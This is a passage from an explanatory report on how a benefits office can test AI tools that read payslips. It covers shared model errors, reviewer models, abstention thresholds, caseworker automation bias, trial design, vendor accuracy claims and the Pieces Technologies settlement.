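Chen measured β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The best model answered 83.6% of 330 mathematics problems correctly. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2% (interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Estimating β from the pairwise correlations between models gave only about 2%, so an office has to directly count the cases where every model fails.

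The form of the answer also affected how often all the models failed together. Chen asked models 79 difficult science questions. All the models missed 10 of them (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers, but essentially none when they could choose from a list. When dozens of models choose from a list, at least one will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. Chen used a panel of models to mark the written answers, which adds some uncertainty. In a payslip tool, the amounts are like written answers and the recommendation is like a choice from a very short list. An office that measures co-failure only on recommendations may therefore miss misreadings that the models share.

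Choosing the right model for each case proved hard. On a mixed set of questions, the best of Chen's 15 models reached 92.3% accuracy, and perfect routing among them would have raised this to 96.7%. A trained router achieved about 9% of that gain, with an interval that included zero. When Chen used GPT-5-mini as the router, it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

### Votes against the best single model

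A test of legal knowledge shows the same gap between the questions that at least one model answers correctly and those that a majority vote gets right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by lawyers and law students. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

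Manrique and colleagues attribute the weak result to shared errors, but the panel's make-up must also have contributed. The least accurate model scored 0.577, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Chen's results also suggest that the make-up of a panel matters. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, the vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

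Weighting the votes can also help. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined nine small models on 1,560 questions. Its software estimated each model's reliability only from how the models agreed, without reference answers, and also accounted for how strongly each model favoured its answer. The combination scored 76.9%, which was 2.0 points above the best single model (interval 0.5 to 3.6 points). By the paper's figures, a plain majority vote would have scored about 63%. This result contradicts the claim by Manrique and colleagues that no method can recover the group's knowledge without reference answers, although the gain over one good model is small.

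An office with one clearly better model should therefore not let weaker ones outvote it. The office can still use the weaker models to flag cases, because a flagged case keeps its original recommendation until a person reviews it.

### When the second model reviews an answer

Like a grader, a reviewer can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Suppose the county's reviewer accepts 99% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. It would accept 9,603 correct recommendations and 120 wrong ones, and flag 277 cases, of which 180 are real errors. Blind repetition also let through 120 errors but flagged 360 cases, so this reviewer would save staff time.

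In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) summarise a reviewer's value as verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers before review. The county's verifier gain is 98.8% − 97.0%, or about 1.8 percentage points.

Researchers tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models of another family. More accurate models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family. One possible reason for the small gain from self-checking is that newer models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one family, Qwen3. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical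 problems, so they may not carry over to tasks such as reading a blurred photograph.

Reviewer models also favour answers from models that resemble them. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from a small model in its own family to be correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small model scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

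*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the best evidence for using a different model as the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. When GPT-5.4 did one of the two reviews instead, the pair found 85, or 56.7%. The difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval of 7 to 22 points.

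Replacing one review with GPT-5.4's helped, but this may be because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model from the one that wrote the texts. Of the same 145 errors, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, also reviewed texts it hadn't written, but it did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

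The size of the gain is uncertain too. Across other combinations of the same runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the headline figures are the top of each range. A program decided whether a comment matched a planted error, and a matching line number was enough. On average, about 30% of the comments in each review matched a planted error, although some of the others may have pointed to real faults. A checker with that record would create a lot of work for county staff.

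Song's results are consistent with the disappointing results from voting. In a vote, the correct models have to outnumber the wrong ones, whereas in a review a single model can point out an error that all the others missed. A different model can therefore be useful as a reviewer even if it would add nothing to a voting panel.

Adding more reviews also has limits. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a chain of reviews in which an answer passes only if every review accepts it. Suppose each review misses, on average, 30% of the county's 300 errors. If the reviews were independent, fewer than one error would remain after five. With a correlation of 0.3 between reviews, Han's formula leaves about 15, or 20 times as many. The first review catches the easy errors, and those that remain are the ones the next review is most likely to miss. If every review would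 accept the same 10% of the errors, 30 will pass however many reviews the county adds. Each extra review also rejects some correct recommendations, so a long chain can do more harm than good.

### Measuring shared errors and choosing a checker

None of the published overlap rates can tell a county how often a particular checker will repeat its tool's errors on its payslips. The county can measure this with cases that already have reference answers:

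1. Run each candidate checker exactly as it would run on live cases, with the same images or extracted text. Use the cases set aside for improving the prompt, and keep the locked test set for the checker that wins.
2. For each candidate, count the cases in which both models are right, only the tool is wrong, only the checker is wrong, and both are wrong. For amounts and dates, also count how often the two wrong values match.
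3. Compare the number of shared errors with the number that independence predicts, which is the tool's errors times the checker's errors, divided by the number of cases. Twelve errors each in 400 cases would produce 0.36 shared errors on average.
4. Read every case on which both models failed. Manrique and colleagues found that some of their hardest questions were ambiguous or depended on a document that the models never received. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, people as well as models disagreed about whether erratic driving pointed to drunkenness or a traffic offence. Such cases need a clearer rule or a corrected reference answer, and another model won't help.
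5. Calculate how many errors would pass and how many cases staff would have to examine in a normal month.

Twelve errors are enough to show that the two models' errors overlap, but too few to measure how much. If the checker repeated 5 of the 12, the 95% interval for its repeat rate would be 15% to 72%, or about 45 to 217 unnoticed errors a month. If it repeated 40 of 100, the interval would be 30% to 50%. The county can collect more errors while marking the fewest cases by marking recommended denials, because 7.5% of those are wrong. About 1,330 recommended denials should contain 100 wrongful ones, whereas a random sample would need more than 3,300 cases to yield 100 errors of any kind.

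The county should use errors that the tool actually made, because planted errors may be easier to spot. Han warns that a checker can do well on planted errors while missing the mistakes that the model it checks tends to make. Han cites a test in which 14 open-weight models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they caught the same errors when they came from someone else.

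Agreement from a second model can't replace reference answers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that a second model agreed with all 40 decisions it re-examined, but does not count this as verification because both models could make the same error. With only 40 cases, the true disagreement rate could also still be about 7%.

Suppose the county estimates these monthly results for three invented candidates from its measurements. The harm figures use the county's earlier costs of $2,400 per wrongful denial and $800 per wrongful grant, with equal numbers of each.

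| Candidate checker | Its own errors | Tool's errors that pass | Cases flagged | Harm from errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own model, run again | 300 | 240 | 120 | $384,000 |
| Another provider's model, reading the extracted text | 300 | 120 | 360 | $192,000 |
| A less accurate model, reading the photograph | 500 | 75 | 650 | $120,000 |

The least accurate candidate is the best checker here because it repeats the fewest of the tool's errors. At ten minutes a case, its 650 flags take staff about 108 hours, 48 more than the second candidate's, and prevent 45 more errors. It is also the only candidate that brings wrongful denials below the limit of 50, to about 38. These results assume that staff resolve the flagged cases correctly. A weaker model won't always have this advantage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't in Song's experiment, so the county has to measure how many of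 the tool's errors a checker repeats before relying on it.

The county can halve the work by running this checker only on recommended denials. If the checker's errors are also half wrongful denials and half wrongful grants, this produces about 325 flags and still leaves 38 wrongful denials. All 150 wrongful grants remain, which is exactly the county's limit. The county has to measure the overlap again whenever either provider updates its model.

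## Sending cases to a person and testing whether that works

When the county's two models disagree, the pipeline makes no recommendation and sends the case to a caseworker, which is a form of abstention. Disagreement gives only a yes or a no, so the county gets 360 referrals a month whether its staff have time for 200 or for 2,000. If the office has a score that is lower for more doubtful cases, it can refer every case below a threshold and move the threshold to trade errors against staff time.

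### Three scores for doubtful cases

| Score | How the county would get it | Extra cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model adds a percentage to its answer | Almost none | Errors the model states with high confidence |
| Agreement across runs | The tool processes each case ten times, and a program compares the answers | Nine more answers per case | Errors the tool repeats every time |
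| Failed checks | A program counts the coded checks that the record fails | Very little | Errors that break no rule |

A model generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its answer, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 16 AI systems with 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. When they compared right and wrong answers from the same system, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system. Chance would give 50%. More accurate systems were not better at this. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and a threshold for sending cases to a person cannot separate cases that have the same score.

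A simple way to measure agreement across runs is to count the runs that gave the most common answer. A more refined measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of runs in each group. Ten identical answers score 0, and a split of seven to three scores 0.61.

Failed checks give a coarse score, but they show the caseworker where to look. A note that net pay does not equal gross pay minus deductions is more useful than a confidence score of 62%. The county could refer every record that fails a check and rank the rest by agreement. It would then have to test the combined rule as a whole, because the two scores may pick out many of the same cases.

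### Choosing a threshold and freezing it

The threshold needs two sets of cases with reference answers, one for choosing it and one for confirming it:

1. Before looking at any results, staff write down the score, the candidate thresholds and the highest error rate they will allow among accepted cases, meaning those the pipeline does not refer.
2. They run the tool on the first set. For each threshold, they count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
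3. They choose the threshold that refers the fewest cases while staying below the limit with some room to spare.
4. They freeze the threshold and the rest of the pipeline, run the second set, and calculate the upper confidence bound for accepted cases. If the bound is above the limit, the threshold fails, and another attempt needs new cases.

The margin matters because the threshold that looks best on the first set probably does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds on 375 cases and tested them on the other 375. Across the targets they tried, only 46% of thresholds that had just met the target on the first set passed on the second. When the researchers required an extra five percentage points on the first set, 95% passed.

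Suppose the invented county tests its disagreement rule on 400 new cases. It would expect to accept the recommendations in about 386 of them, and about five of those recommendations would be wrong. That is an error rate of 1.3%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.7%. The county could claim that fewer than 3% of accepted recommendations are wrong, but not that fewer than 2% are.

An office also has to count what happens to the referred cases. If the pipeline accepts a share *c* of cases and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the rest right, the accuracy of the whole process is

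*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Chatrath and colleagues used this formula to compare systems. Without review, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To support a claim that at least 76% of cases would end with the right answer, Sonnet 5 had to refer 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2%. Working back from the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% on the cases Sonnet 5 kept and about 78% on those GPT-5.4 kept. Sonnet 5 needed fewer referrals because its stated confidence was better at picking out its errors. Tools with similar accuracy can therefore need different numbers of staff to review cases.

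No clinician reviewed the referred cases in this study. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no threshold could have raised the accuracy of the whole process above 90%. They also calculated that reviewers would need to be at least 68% accurate for Sonnet 5 to pass, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GLM-5.2 failed, and would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because it referred only 10.9% of cases and its overall accuracy depended mostly on cases nobody would check. An office can use the same calculation to find out how accurate its reviewers need to be, then test whether they reach that level.

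### What an error guarantee promises

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set thresholds by an upper confidence bound. Their method accepts as many answers as it can while keeping the bound on the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. If no threshold achieves this, it reports that the limit is unattainable. They scored answers by semantic entropy over ten runs and tried 100 random splits of the questions into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it. These are the results for a limit of 5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

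| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Splits with a usable threshold | Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 100 | 66% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 100 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 14 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 0 | None | None |

These models are small and old, but the pattern is useful. Abstention cut Qwen2.5-14B's error rate by almost three-quarters but left a third of the questions unanswered. A weaker model had to leave far more unanswered to meet the limit, and the weakest could not meet it.

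In the Vicuna-13B row, the average error rate was above the limit in the 14 splits that produced a threshold. This does not by itself violate the guarantee, which is that the method will rarely choose a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, and which counts the 86 splits with no threshold as successes. When a limit is barely attainable, the method tends to find a threshold only when the error rate in the first set happens to be misleadingly low. A county that finds a usable threshold after several failed attempts should suspect that this has happened. The experiments also departed from the proof, which requires a fixed list of thresholds and a stricter bound for each one. Dong and Shinnou instead tried every score in the first set without that correction.

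A limit on errors can also refer to either of two rates: the share of accepted cases that are wrong, or the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. The first rate is 20% and the second is 2%. At the same rates, a tool handling the county's 10,000 cases would accept 1,000, get 200 of those wrong, and leave 9,000 for staff to decide. A vendor could describe this as a 2% error rate, lower than the 3% of the tool without abstention, although one in five of the accepted recommendations would be wrong.

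The county needs to know both accepted errors as a share of all cases, which determines how many people the tool harms, and the error rate among accepted cases, which shows how far staff can trust an unflagged recommendation. Under the disagreement rule the two are almost equal, at 1.20% and 1.24%, because the pipeline accepts nearly everything. If half of the 120 unflagged errors are wrongful denials, at least 3.1% of the accepted denials are wrong, compared with about 0.8% of the accepted grants. A separate, stricter threshold for denials would reduce that gap.

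Sun and colleagues use a chain of three models, where each one either accepts its own answer or passes the question to a more expensive model. They control accepted errors as a share of all cases. A stage that accepts *m* wrong answers in a test of *n* questions meets its error budget if (*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is within that budget. With no errors in 400 cases, this gives 0.25%, while the county's 95% upper bound for the same result is 0.75%. The 0.25% figure is a weaker guarantee because it limits the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a particular office could do worse by chance.

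The main results use an error budget of 45%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the cheapest of the three models got only 25% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them, so a guarantee of staying under 45% means little there. The guarantee also excludes errors on questions that all three models decline, even though the chain still returns an answer to them. A county that used this definition would leave its reviewers' mistakes out of the error rate.

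Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that live cases come from the same mix as the test cases. A new payslip format or a seasonal change in applicants would break that assumption. The guarantees also require the model and its settings to stay the same, so they would no longer hold after a model update.

### When reviewers miss errors

A caseworker formally decides every case in the invented county, but suppose staff reopen the payslip only when a case is flagged and otherwise sign off the recommendation. Of the 360 flagged cases, 180 have wrong recommendations. If reviewers catch 70% of those, they correct 126 and leave 54. With the 120 errors that were never flagged, 174 remain, so the error rate falls from 3% to 1.7%. Perfect reviewers would reduce it to 1.2%. Reviewers can also overturn correct recommendations, and doing so in 5% of the other 180 flagged cases would add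 nine errors.

Whether the county meets its limit of 50 wrongful denials a month can depend on the reviewers' catch rate. The checker that reads the photograph flags 225 errors and misses 75, about 38 of which are wrongful denials, so the county would meet the limit if reviewers caught every flagged error. If they catch 70% of them, about 143 errors remain, including about 71 wrongful denials. To meet the limit, reviewers would have to catch at least 89% of the flagged errors.

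The county has to measure the catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, separately because a single accuracy figure can obscure it, as with a grader model. For example, if half of the flagged recommendations are correct, a reviewer who leaves all of those unchanged and catches 80% of the errors is right 90% of the time.

Automation bias means relying too heavily on a system's output and discounting evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people both act on wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems the systems don't flag. In the county, acting on wrong advice leaves the 54 errors uncorrected, and overlooking unflagged problems leaves the other 120. How strong the bias is seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions, so a catch rate from another agency may not apply.

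### How chatbot advice changes caseworkers' answers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how right and wrong advice affects caseworkers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers drew the topics from errors that government auditors had found in real cases, and at least two experts verified the correct answer to each question.

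A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with older OpenAI models, and experts helped choose the most useful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 100% down to 53%.

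| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, and a better one helped more, but the gains levelled off. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by following it.

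The same caseworkers also followed wrong advice. On the 35 questions for which the study used a wrong suggestion, the control group scored 38%. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly. They cut accuracy on those questions by about two-thirds.

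Caseworkers could barely tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality.

Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct advice a larger problem than wrong advice as chatbots improve. For a review queue like the county's, wrong advice matters more, because half of the flagged recommendations are wrong. Reading a payslip is also closer to the study's easy questions than to the hard ones. Suppose a reviewer would get 95% of these cases right without the tool. If a wrong recommendation cut that accuracy by two-thirds, the reviewer would catch only about 32% of the flagged errors, and 243 errors a month would remain. This estimate illustrates the risk but isn't a forecast, because only four of the 35 questions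 were easy and the caseworkers in the experiment had no flag telling them which suggestions to doubt.

Other features of the experiment limit what we can predict from it. Caseworkers did not have to write their own prompts and could not look anything up. More than a third failed an attention check, although the results were similar when they were excluded. These caseworkers advise applicants on many programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. Eligibility staff who apply one rule all day may find it easier to reject bad advice.

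Nava, which built the chatbot tested in the study, gives the gain as 40%. This appears to be a relative figure, since *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports a gain of 21 percentage points on a base of 49%, which is a rise of 43%. Nava also ran a 14-week live pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use fell over time. An office that multiplied the gain from the experiment by its whole caseload would therefore overestimate the benefit.

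### Making a recommendation easier to check

Having the tool explain its recommendations can make people rely more on wrong advice. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. People also relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation. The county could ask reviewers to enter the gross pay from the payslip before the tool's value appears. This takes longer, but it may be practical for 360 flagged cases.

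*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps staff at the Los Angeles court review debt cases in which the person sued has not responded. The tool assesses each legal requirement and, to make checking easy, highlights the supporting passage in the original documents, which average about 55 pages a case. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching.

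This is better evidence for citations than a survey of whether users like them, but the study compared the tool with citations to no tool at all, so it cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. The students also had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case and have over a dozen requirements to verify. Staff under that pressure might accept a recommendation without opening the highlighted passage. A payslip has only one page, so the county would gain less from faster searching, but a box around the gross pay would still help a reviewer compare the two numbers.

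### The unemployment insurance trial in Colorado

When someone claims unemployment benefits after leaving a job, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker or the employer for more facts before deciding. A trial in Colorado tested a tool, built by Magesh and colleagues, that suggests topics to follow up and drafts the questions. The tool ran on small open-weight models inside the state's secure computer system because the claims data could not leave that system.

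Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. They used the tool in alternate weeks, and whether they started with or without it was random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts, fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted during the trial. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. Their 1,598 comparisons also included the questions the agency originally sent and drafts by the model alone.

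All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved time, and the measurements gave little evidence that it did. Drafting was four seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 instead of 3.8, but reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it (p = 0.37).

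The tool looked much better against the historical record. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the original questions in 54% of comparisons and the original questions in 31%. With only 90 comparisons, this difference is suggestive (p = 0.1). But reviewers also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. Most of the apparent improvement over past work could therefore have occurred without AI.

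Magesh and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- The agency chose the eight adjudicators, who may have been more skilled than average.
- The trial had no backlog, and its interface put the relevant facts in one place, so adjudicators could work more carefully than usual.
- People may take more care when they know that researchers are studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect.

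All three would make unaided staff look better in the trial than in everyday work. The tool might therefore help more in a real backlog, when an agency has many new staff, but the trial did not test that. With eight participants, it could also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Two adjudicators said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Without the tool, their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. The tool may therefore narrow differences in draft quality between staff, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped together based on the adjudicators' survey answers.

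Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. This is encouraging for drafting, where adjudicators expect to revise. But the trial included no deliberately planted wrong facts or recommendations, so it does not establish that adjudicators would catch them.

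### Testing the tool together with its users

The Home Office removed faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them, so its pilot could not measure whether people catch errors. To measure this, a county has to show reviewers wrong recommendations under controlled conditions. It can use past cases with reference answers, so no applicant is affected.

The choice of groups determines what the trial can explain. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends comparing at least three groups: people working alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who see the prediction with reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends recording decision time, how often people correct the system, and how serious the remaining errors are. The county could give one group only the payslip, a second group the recommendation as well, and a third group both, with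 the relevant line highlighted. A fourth group could enter the gross pay before seeing the tool's value.

Planted errors are necessary because natural ones are rare. A reviewer would see about one error in every 100 unflagged recommendations. The county should plant mistakes the tool has actually made, because errors invented by staff may be easier to spot. Gosciak and colleagues did this with their chatbot's wrong answers. The test also needs correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers overturn them.

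The proportion of errors in a test should be realistic for the queue being tested. About half of the recommendations in the flagged queue are wrong, so a test with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations is realistic there. For unflagged cases, a test with that many errors would probably make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work. Studies of trust have found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes early on.

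Suppose 20 reviewers each see ten wrong and ten correct recommendations from the flagged queue. At ten minutes a case, the test takes about 67 hours of reviewer time. If they catch 140 of the 200 errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 76% if every result is independent. But some reviewers are more careful than others, so results from the same reviewer are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the 200 results carry as much information as about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 61% to 79%. Adding reviewers therefore narrows the interval more than giving the same reviewers more cases.

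A single session also cannot show how reviewers behave after months with the tool. They may come to trust it too much, grow tired of false alarms, or learn which recommendations to doubt. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed such changes. They propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. The tool still runs out of sight for people who don't have it at the time, so researchers know what it would have recommended.

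For the county, the design could compare reviewers in the eighth week of a trial, on cases where the tool is wrong. The accuracy figures here are invented:

| Effect | Who is compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Reviewers who have just received the tool (80%) and reviewers who never had it (95%) | −15 points |
| Habituation | Reviewers who have had it for eight weeks (70%) and reviewers who have just received it (80%) | −10 points |
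| Global | Reviewers who have had it for eight weeks (70%) and reviewers who never had it (95%) | −25 points |
| Skilling | Reviewers who have just lost it after seven weeks (90%) and reviewers who never had it (95%) | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-day trial would find only the 15-point loss. A large immediate effect suggests changing the interface, while a growing one suggests training staff or rotating them between tasks. The skilling effect matters if the tool breaks down and staff have to work without it.

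By the same reasoning, the Colorado trial may have understated the tool's benefit. Adjudicators switched between working with and without the tool every week, so they may have learned useful questions from it and kept asking them in the weeks without it.

Reviewers in the county's trial should also work at their normal pace, with their usual number of cases waiting. If they have ten minutes for each payslip in the trial and two minutes afterwards, the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

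## Why a vendor's accuracy figure is not enough

An office that relies on the vendor's accuracy figure to skip most of this testing may miss a higher error rate in its own cases. Suppose the vendor of the invented county's tool advertises an error rate of 1%, based on 30,000 cases at 50 other offices. The county's own test of 400 cases found an error rate of 3%.

The vendor has several advantages. Its estimate is more precise, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 1.1%, compared with 1.6% to 5.2% for the county's. Its engineers know how the tool works, and it can pay specialists to settle the reference answers, while the county uses caseworkers who have other work to do. It also sees rare cases more often, since a payslip format that turns up once a year in one county turns up about once a week across 50. A vendor that exaggerates risks losing its clients, so it has some reason to be careful. An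 office that trusts the vendor also saves about 200 hours of marking, which staff could spend on applicants.

All of this holds only if the vendor measured what the county needs to know. Checking more cases makes an estimate more precise, but an estimate based on other offices' payslips may still be wrong for the county's.

### What an honest figure can leave out

Suppose the tool gets 0.5% of digital payslips wrong and 5.5% of photographed ones. At the vendor's other clients, 10% of uploads are photographs, so the error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. In the county, half are photographs, so the same tool has an error rate of 3%. Both figures are correct. If the vendor had published a separate rate for each type of document, the county could have worked out its own rate before buying the tool.

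The vendor may also count errors differently. If it counts wrong fields, a 1% error rate can mean that up to 10% of ten-field records contain a wrong value. If it counts only hallucinations, or only errors it considers severe, a missed payslip may not count.

An accuracy figure applies to one version of the tool in one configuration. The vendor may have tested last year's model, or a prompt without the county's rule on bonuses.

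Testing only one component can overstate the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose text extraction, the model's reading and the application of the rule each work in 99% of cases, independently, and a failure at any step makes the recommendation wrong. Then only 0.99³, or about 97%, of recommendations are right. A vendor that tests only the model's reading, using perfectly typed text, would report 99%. If the vendor's staff correct the output before anyone counts the errors, the figure also does not apply to an office that receives uncorrected output.

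Finally, the vendor chooses which results to publish. Suppose a tool's true error rate is 3% and the vendor runs ten separate tests of 400 cases each. There is a 59% chance that at least one test will show seven errors or fewer, a rate of 1.75% or less. Advertising only that test would mislead buyers about the tool's error rate, even though the result is real.

### The reputation of the model's maker

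A vendor may defend its accuracy figure by naming the company whose model its tool uses. The largest AI companies test their models far more than any county could, and a good reputation is a sensible reason to shortlist a tool. But the company tested its model on tasks it chose, without the vendor's extraction software or the county's prompt. A new version of a model can also perform worse than the previous one. On Public Benefits Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about six points below Claude Opus 5.

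Government testing of a model does not show how well it will do a particular public service's work. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The agreements support work on national security, and developers often supply models with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can study dangerous capabilities. A vendor could truthfully say that government experts have examined its model, and a benefits office would still not know how well the model reads payslips.

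### The Pieces Technologies settlement

A dispute in Texas was about an advertised error rate that few buyers could have checked. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for doctors, nurses and case managers. In August 2023, the company announced that the tool had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients within seven months (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It gave the tool's "severe hallucination rate" as less than 0.1% and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract.

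Pieces also advertised a rate of fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, a hundred times lower than the rate in its announcement. The two are easy to confuse because the announcement's opening lines give the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign. That means less than 0.1%, while 1 per 100,000 is 0.001%. In a million summaries, the higher rate would mean up to 1,000 severe hallucinations and the lower rate up to ten. The tool may have improved between the two claims, or Pieces may have changed how it counted.

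On 18 September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. Paxton's investigation found that the company's advertised accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The announcement did not give a corrected rate or explain how investigators reached their finding.

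Pieces paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how much to rely on them. It also had to explain its performance measures more clearly and warn customers how the products could cause harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The agreement runs for five years, though the attorney general can end it on request after one year.

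Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that Paxton's announcement misrepresented the agreement, and that the agreement dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, so its figures relied on a system that took several years to build.

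Pieces had a point that no standard existed, but its absence also made the company's figure less useful to buyers. A hospital that counts a wrong drug dose as a severe error needs to know whether the vendor does too.

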